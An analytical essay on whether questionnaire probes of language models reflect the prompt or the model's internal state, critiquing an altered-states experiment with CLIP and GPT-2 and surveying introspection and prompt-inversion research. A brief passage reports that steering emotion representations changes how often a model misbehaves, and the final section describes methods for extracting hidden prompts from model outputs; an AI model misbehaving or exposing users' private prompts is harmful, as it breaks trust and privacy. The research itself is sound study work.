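# Circularity in questionnaire probes of language models: does the generated text reflect the prompt or the model's internal state?

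## What a questionnaire probe measures and when it is circular

A questionnaire probe gives a language model items from a psychological questionnaire and treats the text it writes as evidence about the model. An item is a single question or statement, such as "You regularly make new friends". Psychologists wrote most of these items for people. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) notes that researchers who use them on models commonly keep the original wording and only reformat it as an instruction. Such probes are widely used. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) lists studies in which models state their confidence as a number or fill in emotion questionnaires, as well as welfare assessments by the AI company Anthropic in which models rate their own sentiment. Other researchers have used polls and questionnaires to study the politics and morals of models.

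All of this work faces the same difficulty. A model given an item about anxiety will probably write about anxiety, whether or not anything in the model could properly be called anxiety.

### From prompt to response

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the text "so long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. The prompt is the text the model receives at the start, and the response is the text it generates after that.

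A language model generates each token of its response from the whole prompt and the earlier tokens of the response, which the prompt has already influenced. For example, a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* makes "Charles" a likely next word, and "Charles" makes "Darwin" likely. A model could not answer questions if the prompt did not influence its response, so some influence is not a defect.

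A language model's internal state is its pattern of activations while it processes a text. Activations are the numbers the network computes between the input text and the output probabilities, and they change with every token. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that define the network, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Researchers can read parts of the internal state. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the model has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's, and altering them changes its preferences and how often it misbehaves. That paper takes the evidence to concern "emotion concepts, not complete artificial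 emotions", and the measurements don't support a stronger claim.

Researchers also need a way to compare texts, and for this they use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

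The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) build toy embeddings by counting how often a word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer". "Cherry" gets (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information". Modern embeddings come from neural networks instead of counts, but their cosine is interpreted the same way. The formula compares two texts and has no term for the state of whatever wrote them.

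### A rating or a piece of free text

An invented item might read, "I feel restless when nothing is happening." In the rating form of the probe, the prompt contains this item, a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and an instruction to reply with a number only. The model replies "4", and the researcher records the model as fairly restless. *On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (Pikuliak, 2024) describes a real case in which ChatGPT answered 4 to an item about making new friends. On that scale, 6 meant strong disagreement, so the answer would make ChatGPT slightly introverted. Pikuliak calls the question self-evidently absurd when put to a chatbot.

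Some researchers use the model's probabilities for each possible answer instead of a single sampled digit. Martorell and Bianchi ask the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it is "right now", then average the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. On the restlessness item, a model that gave "4" a probability of 0.7 and "2" a probability of 0.3 would score 3.4.

In the free-text form, the prompt can be the questionnaire item alone, which the model continues with a sentence such as "The house is silent and I keep getting up to look out of the window." A human rater, a second model, or a program that counts certain kinds of words can then score the response. The score can also be the cosine similarity between the response and the item, as in *The age of spiritual machines* (Skipper, Kuc and colleagues, 2024), which used questionnaires about altered states of consciousness. The item is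 then both the prompt and the standard for scoring, so a response can score well simply by staying on the subject.

### What a response may reflect

The "4" and the sentence about the window could each come from the prompt's wording, a disposition stored in the weights, the model's internal state at that moment, or a mixture of these.

Wording is the simplest explanation, since the item mentions restlessness and text about restlessness tends to continue with more of it. But wording can affect answers through more than its topic. Pikuliak discusses StereoSet, a test of social bias in which a model fills the gap in sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with one of two words, here "soft" or "determined". Preferring "soft" is taken as a sign of bias. When researchers swapped "girls" and "boys", the small model RoBERTa behaved almost the same way (the correlation between original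 and swapped sentences was 0.95 for the gender items), so much of its apparent opinion about girls did not depend on the sentence being about girls. The model also tended to prefer the more frequent word.

A disposition is a lasting tendency of the model, fixed by its trained weights and shown across many prompts. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests models with learned preferences by asking about those preferences in a separate context window. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so a faithful report has to draw on the weights. Disabling or freezing individual layers revealed signs that the report and the learned knowledge it describes share a localized cause. One rating on one item is much weaker evidence of a disposition. Pikuliak warns that answers to specifically worded survey questions may be a poor guide to behaviour in other contexts, and that models often produce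 contradictory ideologies side by side.

The model's internal state can change over a conversation. Suppose the restlessness item comes after a long, tedious conversation, during which the activations have come to represent boredom, and this representation raises the probability of "4". After a lively conversation, the same weights would have given "2". Saying that the model is restless *now* describes this temporary state. But the conversation is also part of the prompt, so its words might have produced the "4" without any contribution from a representation of the model's own boredom.

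Disposition and state are easy to confuse because a model can produce true statements about itself without drawing on its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model may have learned to produce it in training. Training data also contain many examples of people introspecting, which a model can imitate. We should therefore expect a good language model to describe itself fluently whether or not it draws on its internal state.

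### Circularity and three meanings of "independent of the prompt"

An inference from a questionnaire response is circular when it treats what the prompt put into the response as a finding about the model. The sentence about the window is good evidence that the model can write about restlessness. Using it as evidence that the model is restless is circular if the questionnaire item alone would account for the sentence.

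The obvious defence against the charge of circularity is that the response is independent of the prompt. This can mean at least three very different things.

A response is independent of the item in a weak sense if it does not repeat the item's words. Skipper and colleagues make a claim of this kind when they describe their responses as "relatively independent" of the prompt text after deleting the prompt. A bare "4" meets this standard. So does the sentence about the silent house, which shares no content word with "I feel restless when nothing is happening", but any reader can see that it came from that item.

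**No statistical dependence.** Write *P* for the prompt and *R* for the response. The two are statistically independent if

Pr(*R* | *P* = *p*) = Pr(*R*) for every prompt *p*,

so that someone who saw only the response could not guess the item better than by chance. (Mutual information measures how far a set of prompts and responses departs from this.) No useful questionnaire satisfies the condition across its items, since answers that bear no relation to the questions do not measure anything. Satisfying it would not help much anyway. A model that prints "4" after every item passes perfectly, and so does a die.

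**Dependence on the internal state when the prompt is held fixed.** Write *S* for the aspect of the internal state that the claim is about, here the model's representation of its own restlessness. An experimenter keeps the prompt the same, sets *S* to one value and then to another, and looks for a change in the response:

Pr(*R* | *P* = *p*, *S* set to *s*₁) ≠ Pr(*R* | *P* = *p*, *S* set to *s*₂).

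Strictly speaking, the report can still depend on the prompt, but it must also depend on something else, and the prompt must not explain the difference. Lindsey calls this requirement grounding, meaning that the description would change accordingly if the internal state were different. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise requires a causal connection between the state and the content of the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies this idea by manipulating the model's hidden states while leaving the visible text unchanged.

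Only this last condition supports a claim about the internal state. In ordinary use, the weights and the text so far determine the activations, so when a researcher changes the item, both the state and the response change, and the two will be correlated whatever the mechanism. Showing that the response passed through the activations is not enough, because every effect of the prompt on the response passes through them. The researcher has to show that the response depended on activations that represent the model's own restlessness, rather than on those that merely encode the words of the item. Asking the same question again does not help distinguish these. Two runs on an identical prompt may yield "4" and "2", but the activations were the same until the first token was sampled, so the difference comes from random sampling.

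A response can depend on both the prompt and the model's internal state, so evidence of one influence is not evidence against the other. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* uses a case in which a model reports its own temperature, a sampling setting whose higher values give more varied text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests such reports and grants that they may be causally sensitive to internal states. But when asked to "generate a crazy sentence", the model often reported a high temperature when the real one was low. The reports may follow the setting to some degree and still be easily changed by the prompt's wording. Interpreting a questionnaire probe therefore requires knowing both whether the state has an effect and how large that effect is relative to the effect of wording.

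Sources disagree about how a model's internal state may influence its report. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* accepts a causal chain that runs through written-out reasoning. Lindsey rules out any description that the model could have inferred from its own earlier output. Lindsey's stricter rule seems better for questionnaire probes, because if the state already shows in the text, a researcher could read the text instead of giving the questionnaire. Even when the influence is internal, though, it is not enough for self-awareness. In Lindsey's thought experiment, someone stimulates the neurons that push a model towards the word "love" while it is answering a question about its thoughts, and the model writes that it is thinking about love. The report depends on the state, but the model may not have recognized that state before it wrote the word.

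### Two older forms of the fault

Neuroscientists met a version of this problem in brain imaging. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called it "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyse and to test it. In their demonstration, they used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain volume) whose activity differed between experimental conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half, and tried to decode from the activity what people had been looking at and what task they were doing. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for both, but random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real data. Accuracy for what people saw fell to about 75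 per cent, still above chance.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42 per cent) of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since the distortion might be small or irrelevant to those claims. Questionnaire probes can also be circular to different degrees.

Collecting fresh data does not work as easily for questionnaire probes. It works in imaging because the leak from selection into test consists of chance patterns, and fresh data have different noise. In a questionnaire probe, the meaning of the item leaks into the response. Every new response to the same item reflects that meaning too, so collecting a thousand of them only measures the leak more precisely.

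Psychology has the closer precedent. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) observed that people in experiments try to be good subjects by working out what the experimenter hopes to find and helping to produce it, often without realising it. Orne called the sum of the cues that convey the hypothesis "demand characteristics". In one experiment from Orne's laboratory, two groups sat for four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group was given the trappings of a sensory deprivation study, including release forms and a red panic button. The other was told it was a control group and had no button. Although neither group underwent sensory deprivation, 13 of 14 measures differed between them in the direction expected from it, six significantly at a lenient 10 per cent level.

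Pikuliak argues that language models are even more susceptible to demand characteristics than people are, but does not measure the difference. The mechanism must differ at least in part, since Orne's subjects wanted the study to succeed, while a model can follow cues in its prompt without wanting that. But the inference from responses fails in the same way for both.

Orne thought it futile to look for an experiment without demand characteristics, and proposed estimating their effect instead. In one method, used in studies of hypnosis, "simulating subjects" who could not be hypnotized were told to pretend that they were, and the experimenter did not know who was pretending. The pretenders fooled even well-trained hypnotists. Orne reasoned that, to the extent that they behaved just like the hypnotized subjects, the cues of the situation could explain the behaviour, and the altered state of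 consciousness might play no part.

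## The altered-states experiment that relied on four safeguards

Jeremy Skipper, a cognitive neuroscientist, and his colleagues used AI models to test a theory that language helps to build people's conscious experience by sorting it into categories. People label a bodily feeling "happy", for example, and use "I" for the self that runs through their life story. High doses of psychedelics and some kinds of meditation can produce a feeling of unity with everything and a loss of the sense of self (ego dissolution). Someone whose verbal categories had stopped working might well describe experience this way. Skipper makes the general case in an interview, *The intimacy of psychedelics, language, and consciousness*, which also draws a parallel with people who have aphasia (a loss of language, usually after brain damage), some of whom report losing their self-narrative and feeling more connected.

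The 2024 experiment applied this theory to multimodal models, which process both text and images. If the theory is right, turning such a model's attention away from language should bring it closer to descriptions of unity and ego-loss than to descriptions of states such as anxiety. Skipper and colleagues also expected the boundaries between categories to blur, so that "giraffe" would become more like "banana".

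### Three questionnaires written for people

About half of the items came from the Altered States of Consciousness Rating Scale. Studerus, Gamma and Vollenweider (2010), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Altered States of Consciousness Rating Scale (OAV)*, sorted 42 of the scale's items into 11 factors, groups of items that people tend to answer alike. The factors include anxiety, unity, disembodiment, spiritual experience and two kinds of visual imagery. The data came from 591 sessions in which healthy volunteers took psilocybin, ketamine or MDMA.

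Skipper and colleagues used three items for each factor, 33 in all. Eight of the factors have exactly three items. Anxiety, unity, and impaired control and cognition have more, so for these the researchers picked the three they thought fit best. *The 3D-ASCr scale*, a revalidation of the questionnaire, points out that the anxiety items also cover alienation, so a different choice of anxiety items could give a language model a rather different subject to write about.

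They also added six ego-loss items from the Ego Dissolution Scale, which *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale* (2023) describes as a ten-item measure of ego dissolution in everyday life. The remaining items came from a meditation questionnaire. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) analysed 1,403 people's answers to 92 questions about "pure awareness", a state that meditators often describe as having no content. Skipper and colleagues took the 12 questions most strongly associated with the questionnaire's factors and rewrote each as two opposite statements. One pair affirms and denies that the experience was like emptiness, a vacuum or a void. Gamma and Metzinger had declined to offer a short form of their questionnaire because they considered it generally unsound to build and evaluate one from the same answers as the long form.

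People who fill in these questionnaires describe an experience they remember. Gamma and Metzinger told their respondents to choose one and answer every question about it. A language model given the same items has no such experience to describe.

### From item to score

For each item, the experiment ran as follows.

1. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, received the item as its prompt and wrote 75 tokens. The temperature was 2, a high setting.
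2. A program deleted the item and kept only the response, which averaged about 62 words.
3. As a baseline, the program drew 75 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and stripped out stray symbols.
4. CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures with matching text, turned the item into an embedding. For this step CLIP was in its ordinary state.
5. Skipper and colleagues rescaled CLIP's attention weights, and the altered version embedded the response and the random text.
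6. The score was the cosine similarity between the item's embedding and the response's embedding. The random text received a score in the same way.

They also ran the analysis with FLAVA, a similar model from Facebook. They used CLIP and FLAVA as encoders, so the models turned text and pictures into embeddings but generated no text.

The researchers paired every text with the same picture, a black square, to imitate closed eyes. The square made up 1 per cent of the item's embedding and half of the response's embedding, and the text made up the rest.

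Attention is the step in which each token (or image patch) takes in information from the others. Skipper and colleagues multiplied the weights that control attention by one number for text and another for images, each between −5 and 5. They used 13 fixed pairs of numbers, plus 500 more spread over each of the four combinations of positive and negative signs, which gave 2,013 altered versions of the encoder. They treated positive numbers as amplifying attention and negative numbers as suppressing it.

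Suppose responses to the unity items still score fairly high when the text weight is negative, but responses to the anxiety items no longer do. Skipper and colleagues would then say that an encoder with less attention to language is closer to unity than to anxiety.

### The contrast between anxiety and unity

The results roughly matched this pattern. Scores fell most where both weights were negative, but they fell more for some factors than for others. To analyse the scores, the researchers fitted generalised additive models, which let the effect of each weight follow a smooth curve of any shape. Three fitted models explained 91%, 86% and 85% of the variance. The weights affected responses differently from random text, and affected some altered states differently from others.

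Those figures are less impressive than they look. An encoder has no randomness, so for a given item and response the two weights determine the score exactly. We should expect a flexible curve to fit the score closely whatever the text is about.

Skipper and colleagues looked for where two factors differed by sliding a small window across a grid of weight settings and running a t-test at each position.

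| Items | Weights at which their responses scored relatively well |
|---|---|
| Anxiety; impaired control and cognition | Positive text weights |
| Complex and elementary imagery | Positive image weights |
| Unity; spiritual experience; disembodiment | Negative text weights, especially with negative image weights |
| Ego-loss | Negative text weights, especially with negative image weights |
| Minimal phenomenal experience (affirming statements) | Only where both weights were negative |
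| Bliss; insight; changed meaning; synaesthesia | No significant difference from anxiety |

In FLAVA, too, unity did relatively well with negative text weights. Skipper and colleagues concluded that reducing the influence of language produces simulated states like unity and ego-loss, and suggested that psychedelics may help patients by breaking down rigid verbal categories. They warned, however, that CLIP and FLAVA are not direct analogues of the human brain and that readers should extrapolate with caution.

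### Four replies to the charge of circularity

Skipper and colleagues list circularity among the limitations of their study. They concede that their descriptions of altered states came from the prompts, but they offer four replies: the high temperature made the text varied, deleting the prompt reduced its direct influence, the scores for different altered states varied in different ways across the weight settings, and they used more than one model. They consider this evidence against "purely circular effects", which is a modest claim, since a result that isn't purely circular can still be mostly circular.

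The design also included a random-token baseline, which serves a similar purpose but is missing from this list. If responses and random text had scored similarly, the scores would have reflected only how the altered encoder affects any string of words.

The four procedures are weak as general safeguards. A response keeps the item's meaning after the item is removed, and temperature adds noise to that meaning without replacing it. Any ordinary sentence differs from random tokens, and the second model receives the same item. The reply that patterns differed across weight settings is stronger, because the experimenters changed those settings while keeping the item the same.

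They also propose that future work generate the text directly from the altered models, which would address the most serious fault in the design.

### The altered encoder wrote none of the text

An unaltered GPT-2 wrote every response before any altered encoder processed it. Write *w* for the text weight in CLIP. For any item *p*,

Pr(*R* | *P* = *p*, *w* = −5) = Pr(*R* | *P* = *p*, *w* = 5),

because nothing that happened in CLIP could reach GPT-2. A claim about an internal state requires the two sides to differ, so the responses cannot be reports of the altered state. They are closer to a set of test sentences that the researchers happened to obtain from a language model, and sentences from a novel would have served much the same purpose.

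The proposed remedy would create the missing link, but the researchers would have to rescale attention in a model that generates text, because CLIP only produces embeddings. The questionnaire item would still be in the prompt. A damaged model might also write vague, impersonal prose, which a scorer could mistake for ego-loss.

*LLMs on Drugs* (2025), a later paper on a similar theme, instead tells a model that it is "on" a psychoactive substance. It keeps the model, the dataset and the sampling settings fixed, and measures how accurately the model reasons, how long it takes and how well it follows instructions. Accuracy on a reasoning task doesn't measure resemblance to the prompt, so this design avoids one form of circularity. But the "state" exists only as words in the prompt, and a change in accuracy shows only that those words had an effect.

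### The item is also the standard

Each response is scored against the item that prompted it, so a response to an anxiety item scores well by being about anxiety. Skipper and colleagues base their claim that a model became more aligned with unity on the finding that text prompted by sentences about unity still resembled those sentences after the encoder had changed.

If the encoder itself had entered something like a state of unity, we would expect this to affect whatever it processed. Even a weather report or a response to an anxiety item should then move towards the unity items as the text weight falls. Scoring every response against every item would test this directly, as would adding neutral texts. The closest the experiment has to a neutral text is the random tokens, which are not ordinary prose.

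The black square adds a complication. Let **p** be the text embedding of the item, **r**(*w*) the text embedding of the response at text weight *w*, and **b**(*v*) the embedding of the black square at image weight *v*. If the mixing is a weighted sum, as the percentages suggest, the top of the cosine fraction is

0.495 **p** · **r**(*w*) + 0.495 **p** · **b**(*v*),

plus two terms with coefficients of only 0.005. The product **p** · **b**(*v*) compares the questionnaire item with a black picture, and the response plays no part in it.

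This could explain the imagery result. All three elementary imagery items, as worded in the Altered States Database's *Questionnaires for acute ASC phenomena*, describe seeing patterns, colours or lights in darkness or with closed eyes, and one of the complex imagery items mentions darkness. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, and a sentence about total darkness is a reasonable caption for a black square. Imagery items may have scored well at positive image weights because they suit the picture. The product is the same for random text on the same item, so subtracting the random text's score would remove much of the effect. But the sliding-window tests compared the scores of two factors with each other.

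### Thousands of settings, three texts

Each of the 11 factors rests on three items. As Skipper and colleagues describe it, GPT-2 wrote one response to each item. At temperature 2, a second response to the same item could easily have been quite different. The 2,013 altered encoders then produced 6,039 scores per factor from the same three texts.

Statisticians call the resulting mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that the psychologist Clark used in 1973 to explain it. Two experimenters study whether people do a language task differently with nouns and with verbs. Each picks a small set of words and tests many people on it. They get significant results in opposite directions because each result holds only for the words in that experimenter's set, so testing more people would not have helped.

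In the altered-states experiment, the encoders take the place of the people. Another thousand weight settings would give more detail about the same three unity texts but no information about other texts on unity. Skipper and colleagues' correction for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this, since it accounts for the number of windows tested, not the number of texts. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), researchers who want to generalise to other stimuli need a statistical model that treats the stimuli as random effects, meaning a sample from all those they could have used. Here that would require a sample of items and of responses to each item. Three texts per factor provide very little data for estimating how much items and responses vary.

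Significance tests are a poor guide here for another reason. White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that a p-value depends on sample size as well as effect size, so someone running a simulation can make even a minuscule effect significant by raising the sample size. The same problem applies here because it is just as easy to create more altered encoders.

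pyGAM, the library that Skipper and colleagues used to fit their curves, prints a warning that its p-values are typically too low when it has estimated the amount of smoothing from the data. The notes for an earlier release, pyGAM (2018), also mention a likely bug in the p-values. These warnings matter less than the shortage of texts, which would remain a problem even if the p-values were correct.

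### Vocabulary as a rival explanation

Even if new responses showed the same contrast between anxiety and unity, the contrast might still come from the kinds of words in the texts. Skipper and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and verbs, and correlated the counts with the scores. At positive text weights, responses with more pronouns, more uses of "I" and more verbs scored higher. When both weights were negative, the scores correlated significantly only with question marks and some other punctuation, and those correlations were negative.

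They connect this with a fading of self-reference in states such as unity. But GPT-2 had already written the responses, so each response contained the same number of pronouns at every setting. The settings changed how strongly pronoun use correlated with a high score. At positive text weights, an encoder that favours texts full of "I" will also favour the anxiety responses if they contain "I" more often.

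The questionnaire's wording makes this plausible. In the Altered States Database's list, all six anxiety items begin with "I". So do all seven items on impaired control and cognition, the other factor that did well at positive text weights. Three of the five unity items begin differently, for example "Everything seemed to unify into a oneness". GPT-2 would tend to continue in the same grammatical person.

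Pronouns can't explain everything, though, because all three disembodiment items contain "I" and disembodiment behaved like unity. The effect may depend on other vocabulary or on meaning. One test would be to rewrite the unity items so that they all begin with "I" and the anxiety items so that none do, generate new responses, and see whether the contrast survives.

### What a negative attention weight does

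The theory is about reducing the influence of language, so it matters whether a negative text weight does that. In each attention layer, the encoder computes three sets of numbers from its tokens, called queries (*Q*), keys (*K*) and values (*V*). The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value the first token takes in:

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*.

Here *d* is the length of a query, and softmax turns the matches into positive shares that add up to 1. Skipper and colleagues multiplied the weights for all three by the same number *w*. Leaving aside some constant terms, the layer then computes

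softmax(*w*² *QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *wV*.

Since *w* is squared inside the softmax, weights of −5 and 5 both multiply the matches by 25, which concentrates attention on a few tokens. They differ only in the sign of the layer's output. A weight of −5 therefore gives a strong signal with its sign reversed, which is hard to describe as less attention to language.

The real minimum is at a weight of 0, where the words have no influence on one another. CLIP takes a text's embedding from the marker at its end, so at 0 the embedding depends only on how many tokens the text has, not on which words it contains. Two responses of equal length, one about terror and one about bliss, would get the same embedding, and any difference between their scores would have to come from the questionnaire items. Moving from 1, the ordinary encoder, down to 0 would have been a fairer test of the theory than comparing positive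 with negative weights.

### What follows from holding the text fixed

The experiment held each item and response fixed while the encoder changed. If the score of a unity response falls slowly as the text weight drops and the score of an anxiety response falls fast, the prompt alone can't explain the difference, because it was the same at every setting. The encoder must treat the two texts differently. Skipper and colleagues cite these differing patterns across weight settings in their reply, and to that extent the reply succeeds. The patterns are a real property of the encoders, even if vocabulary explains them. FLAVA gave a similar result for unity, which makes it less likely that the patterns are a quirk of CLIP.

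Another part of the study avoids circularity because it used no questionnaires or GPT-2 responses. Skipper and colleagues gave each altered encoder the names of objects from 16 categories, such as animals and furniture, and measured how similar the names were within a category ("dog" and "elephant") and across categories ("dog" and "chair"). Similarity within categories changed little, but similarity across categories changed a great deal, most of all at negative text weights. The weights and the type of pair together explained 58 per cent of the variance. This is decent evidence that the alteration disturbs how the encoders separate categories, but the study relies on the questionnaires to connect that disturbance to any state of consciousness.

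The study could also have compared its results with the correlations between factors in the human data. In the drug sessions that Studerus and colleagues analysed, the unity factor correlated at 0.82 with spiritual experience and 0.74 with disembodiment but only 0.28 with anxiety, and anxiety correlated at 0.70 with impaired control and cognition. The encoders grouped these factors in much the same way. But unity also correlated at 0.78 with insight and 0.72 with bliss in the human data, while in the encoders neither insight nor bliss differed significantly from anxiety. The match is partial, and even a full match would be ambiguous, because items about related experiences tend to use related words.

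The study therefore supports a fairly narrow claim. Rescaling attention in CLIP changes the embeddings of different texts in different ways, and at negative text weights, GPT-2's responses to three unity items stayed closer to those items, relative to other settings, than its responses to three anxiety items did. Testing many more responses and items could extend this claim to writing about unity and anxiety in general, but it would still be about how an encoder represents text on those subjects.

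## Deleting the prompt from the output

Text-generation programs often return the prompt and the response as one string. To score the response alone, researchers have to delete the prompt first, as Skipper and colleagues did with their questionnaire items. This deletion happens after the model has finished writing, so it can't change how the prompt influenced the response.

### The overlap that deletion removes

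In the earlier example, the item is "I feel restless when nothing is happening" and the response is "The house is silent and I keep getting up to look out of the window." A crude embedding counts how often each word occurs. If the item stays in the saved text, the cosine similarity between the item and that text is 0.64. This is mostly the item matching itself, since replacing the response with fifteen unrelated words would still give 0.56. After the item is deleted, the unrelated words score 0 and the real response scores 0.18, entirely because it shares the words "I" and "is" with the item.

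If the prompt were not deleted from the output, any text would seem to resemble its item. But a modern embedding would probably place the sentence about the window fairly close to the item, even though they share few words.

Deleting the prompt may also leave copies of its text in the output. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, sometimes repeats its prompt, and a program that cuts the prompt from the start of the string leaves any later copy in place. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They tried several requests designed to expose the prompt. On a set of coding prompts, the best of these recovered the prompt word for word 61.5 per cent of the time from the base model and never from the chat model. They attribute the base model's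 result to its tendency to repeat its context verbatim. GPT-2, which wrote the altered-states responses, is also a base model. Researchers can search the responses they collect for such repeats.

### Mutual information between prompt and response

A response *r* is a sequence of tokens *z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, write its probability after a prompt *p* as a product with one factor for each token:

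P(*r* | *p*) = P(*z*₁ | *p*) × P(*z*₂ | *p*, *z*₁) × … × P(*z*ₙ | *p*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ₋₁).

The prompt appears in every factor. The program samples the whole response from this distribution before anyone deletes the prompt from the output.

Mutual information measures how strongly the response depends on the prompt. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H(*R*) is the average of −log₂ P(*r*), in bits, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022), which uses the measure to choose between prompts, defines it as a reduction in entropy. For prompts and responses this gives

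I(*P*; *R*) = H(*R*) − H(*R* | *P*),

where H(*R* | *P*) is the average uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the prompt. The same quantity is the average of log₂ [P(*r* | *p*) / P(*r*)] over pairs of prompts and responses. It is 0 when the two are statistically independent and positive otherwise.

Suppose a questionnaire has only two items, the one about restlessness and "You regularly make new friends", and a researcher uses them equally often. The model can write only the sentence about the window or one about a party. It writes the window sentence 90 per cent of the time after the restlessness item and 10 per cent of the time after the other item. Both sentences are equally common overall, so H(*R*) is 1 bit. Knowing the item reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

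Before deletion, the saved text contains a copy of the item and so carries the full 1 bit of information about it. After deletion, only the response remains, and it carries 0.53 bits. This is the mutual information I(*P*; *R*), which deletion doesn't change because it depends only on the probabilities of the items and of the responses to them. To lower it, the researcher would have to choose different items or make the model generate text differently.

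Oyama and colleagues estimated this quantity for real models. Using existing prompt-response pairs, they calculated how much including the prompt raises the probability a model assigns to each response. For Qwen2-7B, a base model from Alibaba, the prompt reduced the average negative log-probability of the response by 26 per cent on one collection of pairs and 44 per cent on another. These estimates are rough because the model did not write the responses, but they suggest that responses depend heavily on the prompt in ordinary use.

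### Recovering the prompt from the response

Prompt inversion, the reconstruction of an unknown prompt from a model's outputs, can test whether responses carry information about their prompts. They must if a program given only the responses can reconstruct the prompts better than it could without the responses. Most research on prompt inversion concerns privacy, because companies and users often want to keep their prompts secret.

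Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, sampled 64 Llama 2 responses to each of 30,000 prompts. They then trained T5, a small model that takes in text and writes new text, to produce each prompt from its 64 responses. T5 encoded each response separately, which saved memory, and used all 64 encodings to write the prompt. They trained one T5 model for the base version of Llama 2 and another for the chat version.

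On 1,000 further prompts from the same collection, the inverters recovered the exact prompt 21 per cent of the time for the chat model and 41 per cent for the base model, even though the responses were sampled at a temperature of 1.5. The average cosine similarity between the true and reconstructed prompts was 96.7 out of a maximum of 100 for both models. Many inexact reconstructions were close. For the prompt "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", the inverter produced "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?"

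The cosine similarity of 96.7 is less impressive than it sounds. In the same experiment, adversarial requests for the prompt never recovered one exactly from the chat model, but their output still averaged 85.8. Nazir and colleagues left cosine similarity out of their own results because its scores tend to be so high that the measure seems saturated. Exact recovery is a better measure, though it counts a harmless rewording as a failure.

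Sixty-four responses are also more than most questionnaire probes collect. The altered-states experiment used one response per item, so inverters that work from a single response are more relevant. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained one to write backwards. They started Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on each token of its vocabulary and let it write sequences of up to 256 tokens. They reversed the token order and trained a new model from scratch on the reversed texts, so that it learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one. They then briefly trained it on 400 real prompts with their responses. To recover a prompt, they gave the inverter a reversed response, and it continued backwards into the prompt.

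Suhail and colleagues report an exact-recovery rate of about 65 per cent on 100 test prompts for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, and 35 per cent for the base version. They define an exact match as an identical prompt, which would also score 100 on their token-overlap measure, so the average overlap should be at least as high as the exact-match rate. But for the chat model the average overlap is 63.6 and the exact-match rate is 64.8, and the base model shows the same pattern. The "exact" figure may count something looser, such as individual tokens in the right place. Suhail and colleagues also retrained a version of Zhang and colleagues' inverter for the same chat model, and it scored slightly higher than their own inverter in cosine similarity, at 89.4 against 86.1.

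Other results for single responses are much lower. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to convert a response into an input for the model that wrote it, and the model then generated a guess at the prompt. Across eight collections of prompts, this method recovered 10 per cent exactly from the chat version of Llama 2, compared with 4 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' older method. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) judged that no existing method could reliably recover a model's input from its output text alone. I expect the words of a prompt to be hard to recover from one response, and its subject to be much easier. Ye and colleagues' reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the true prompts, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted 74 per cent of the reconstructions.

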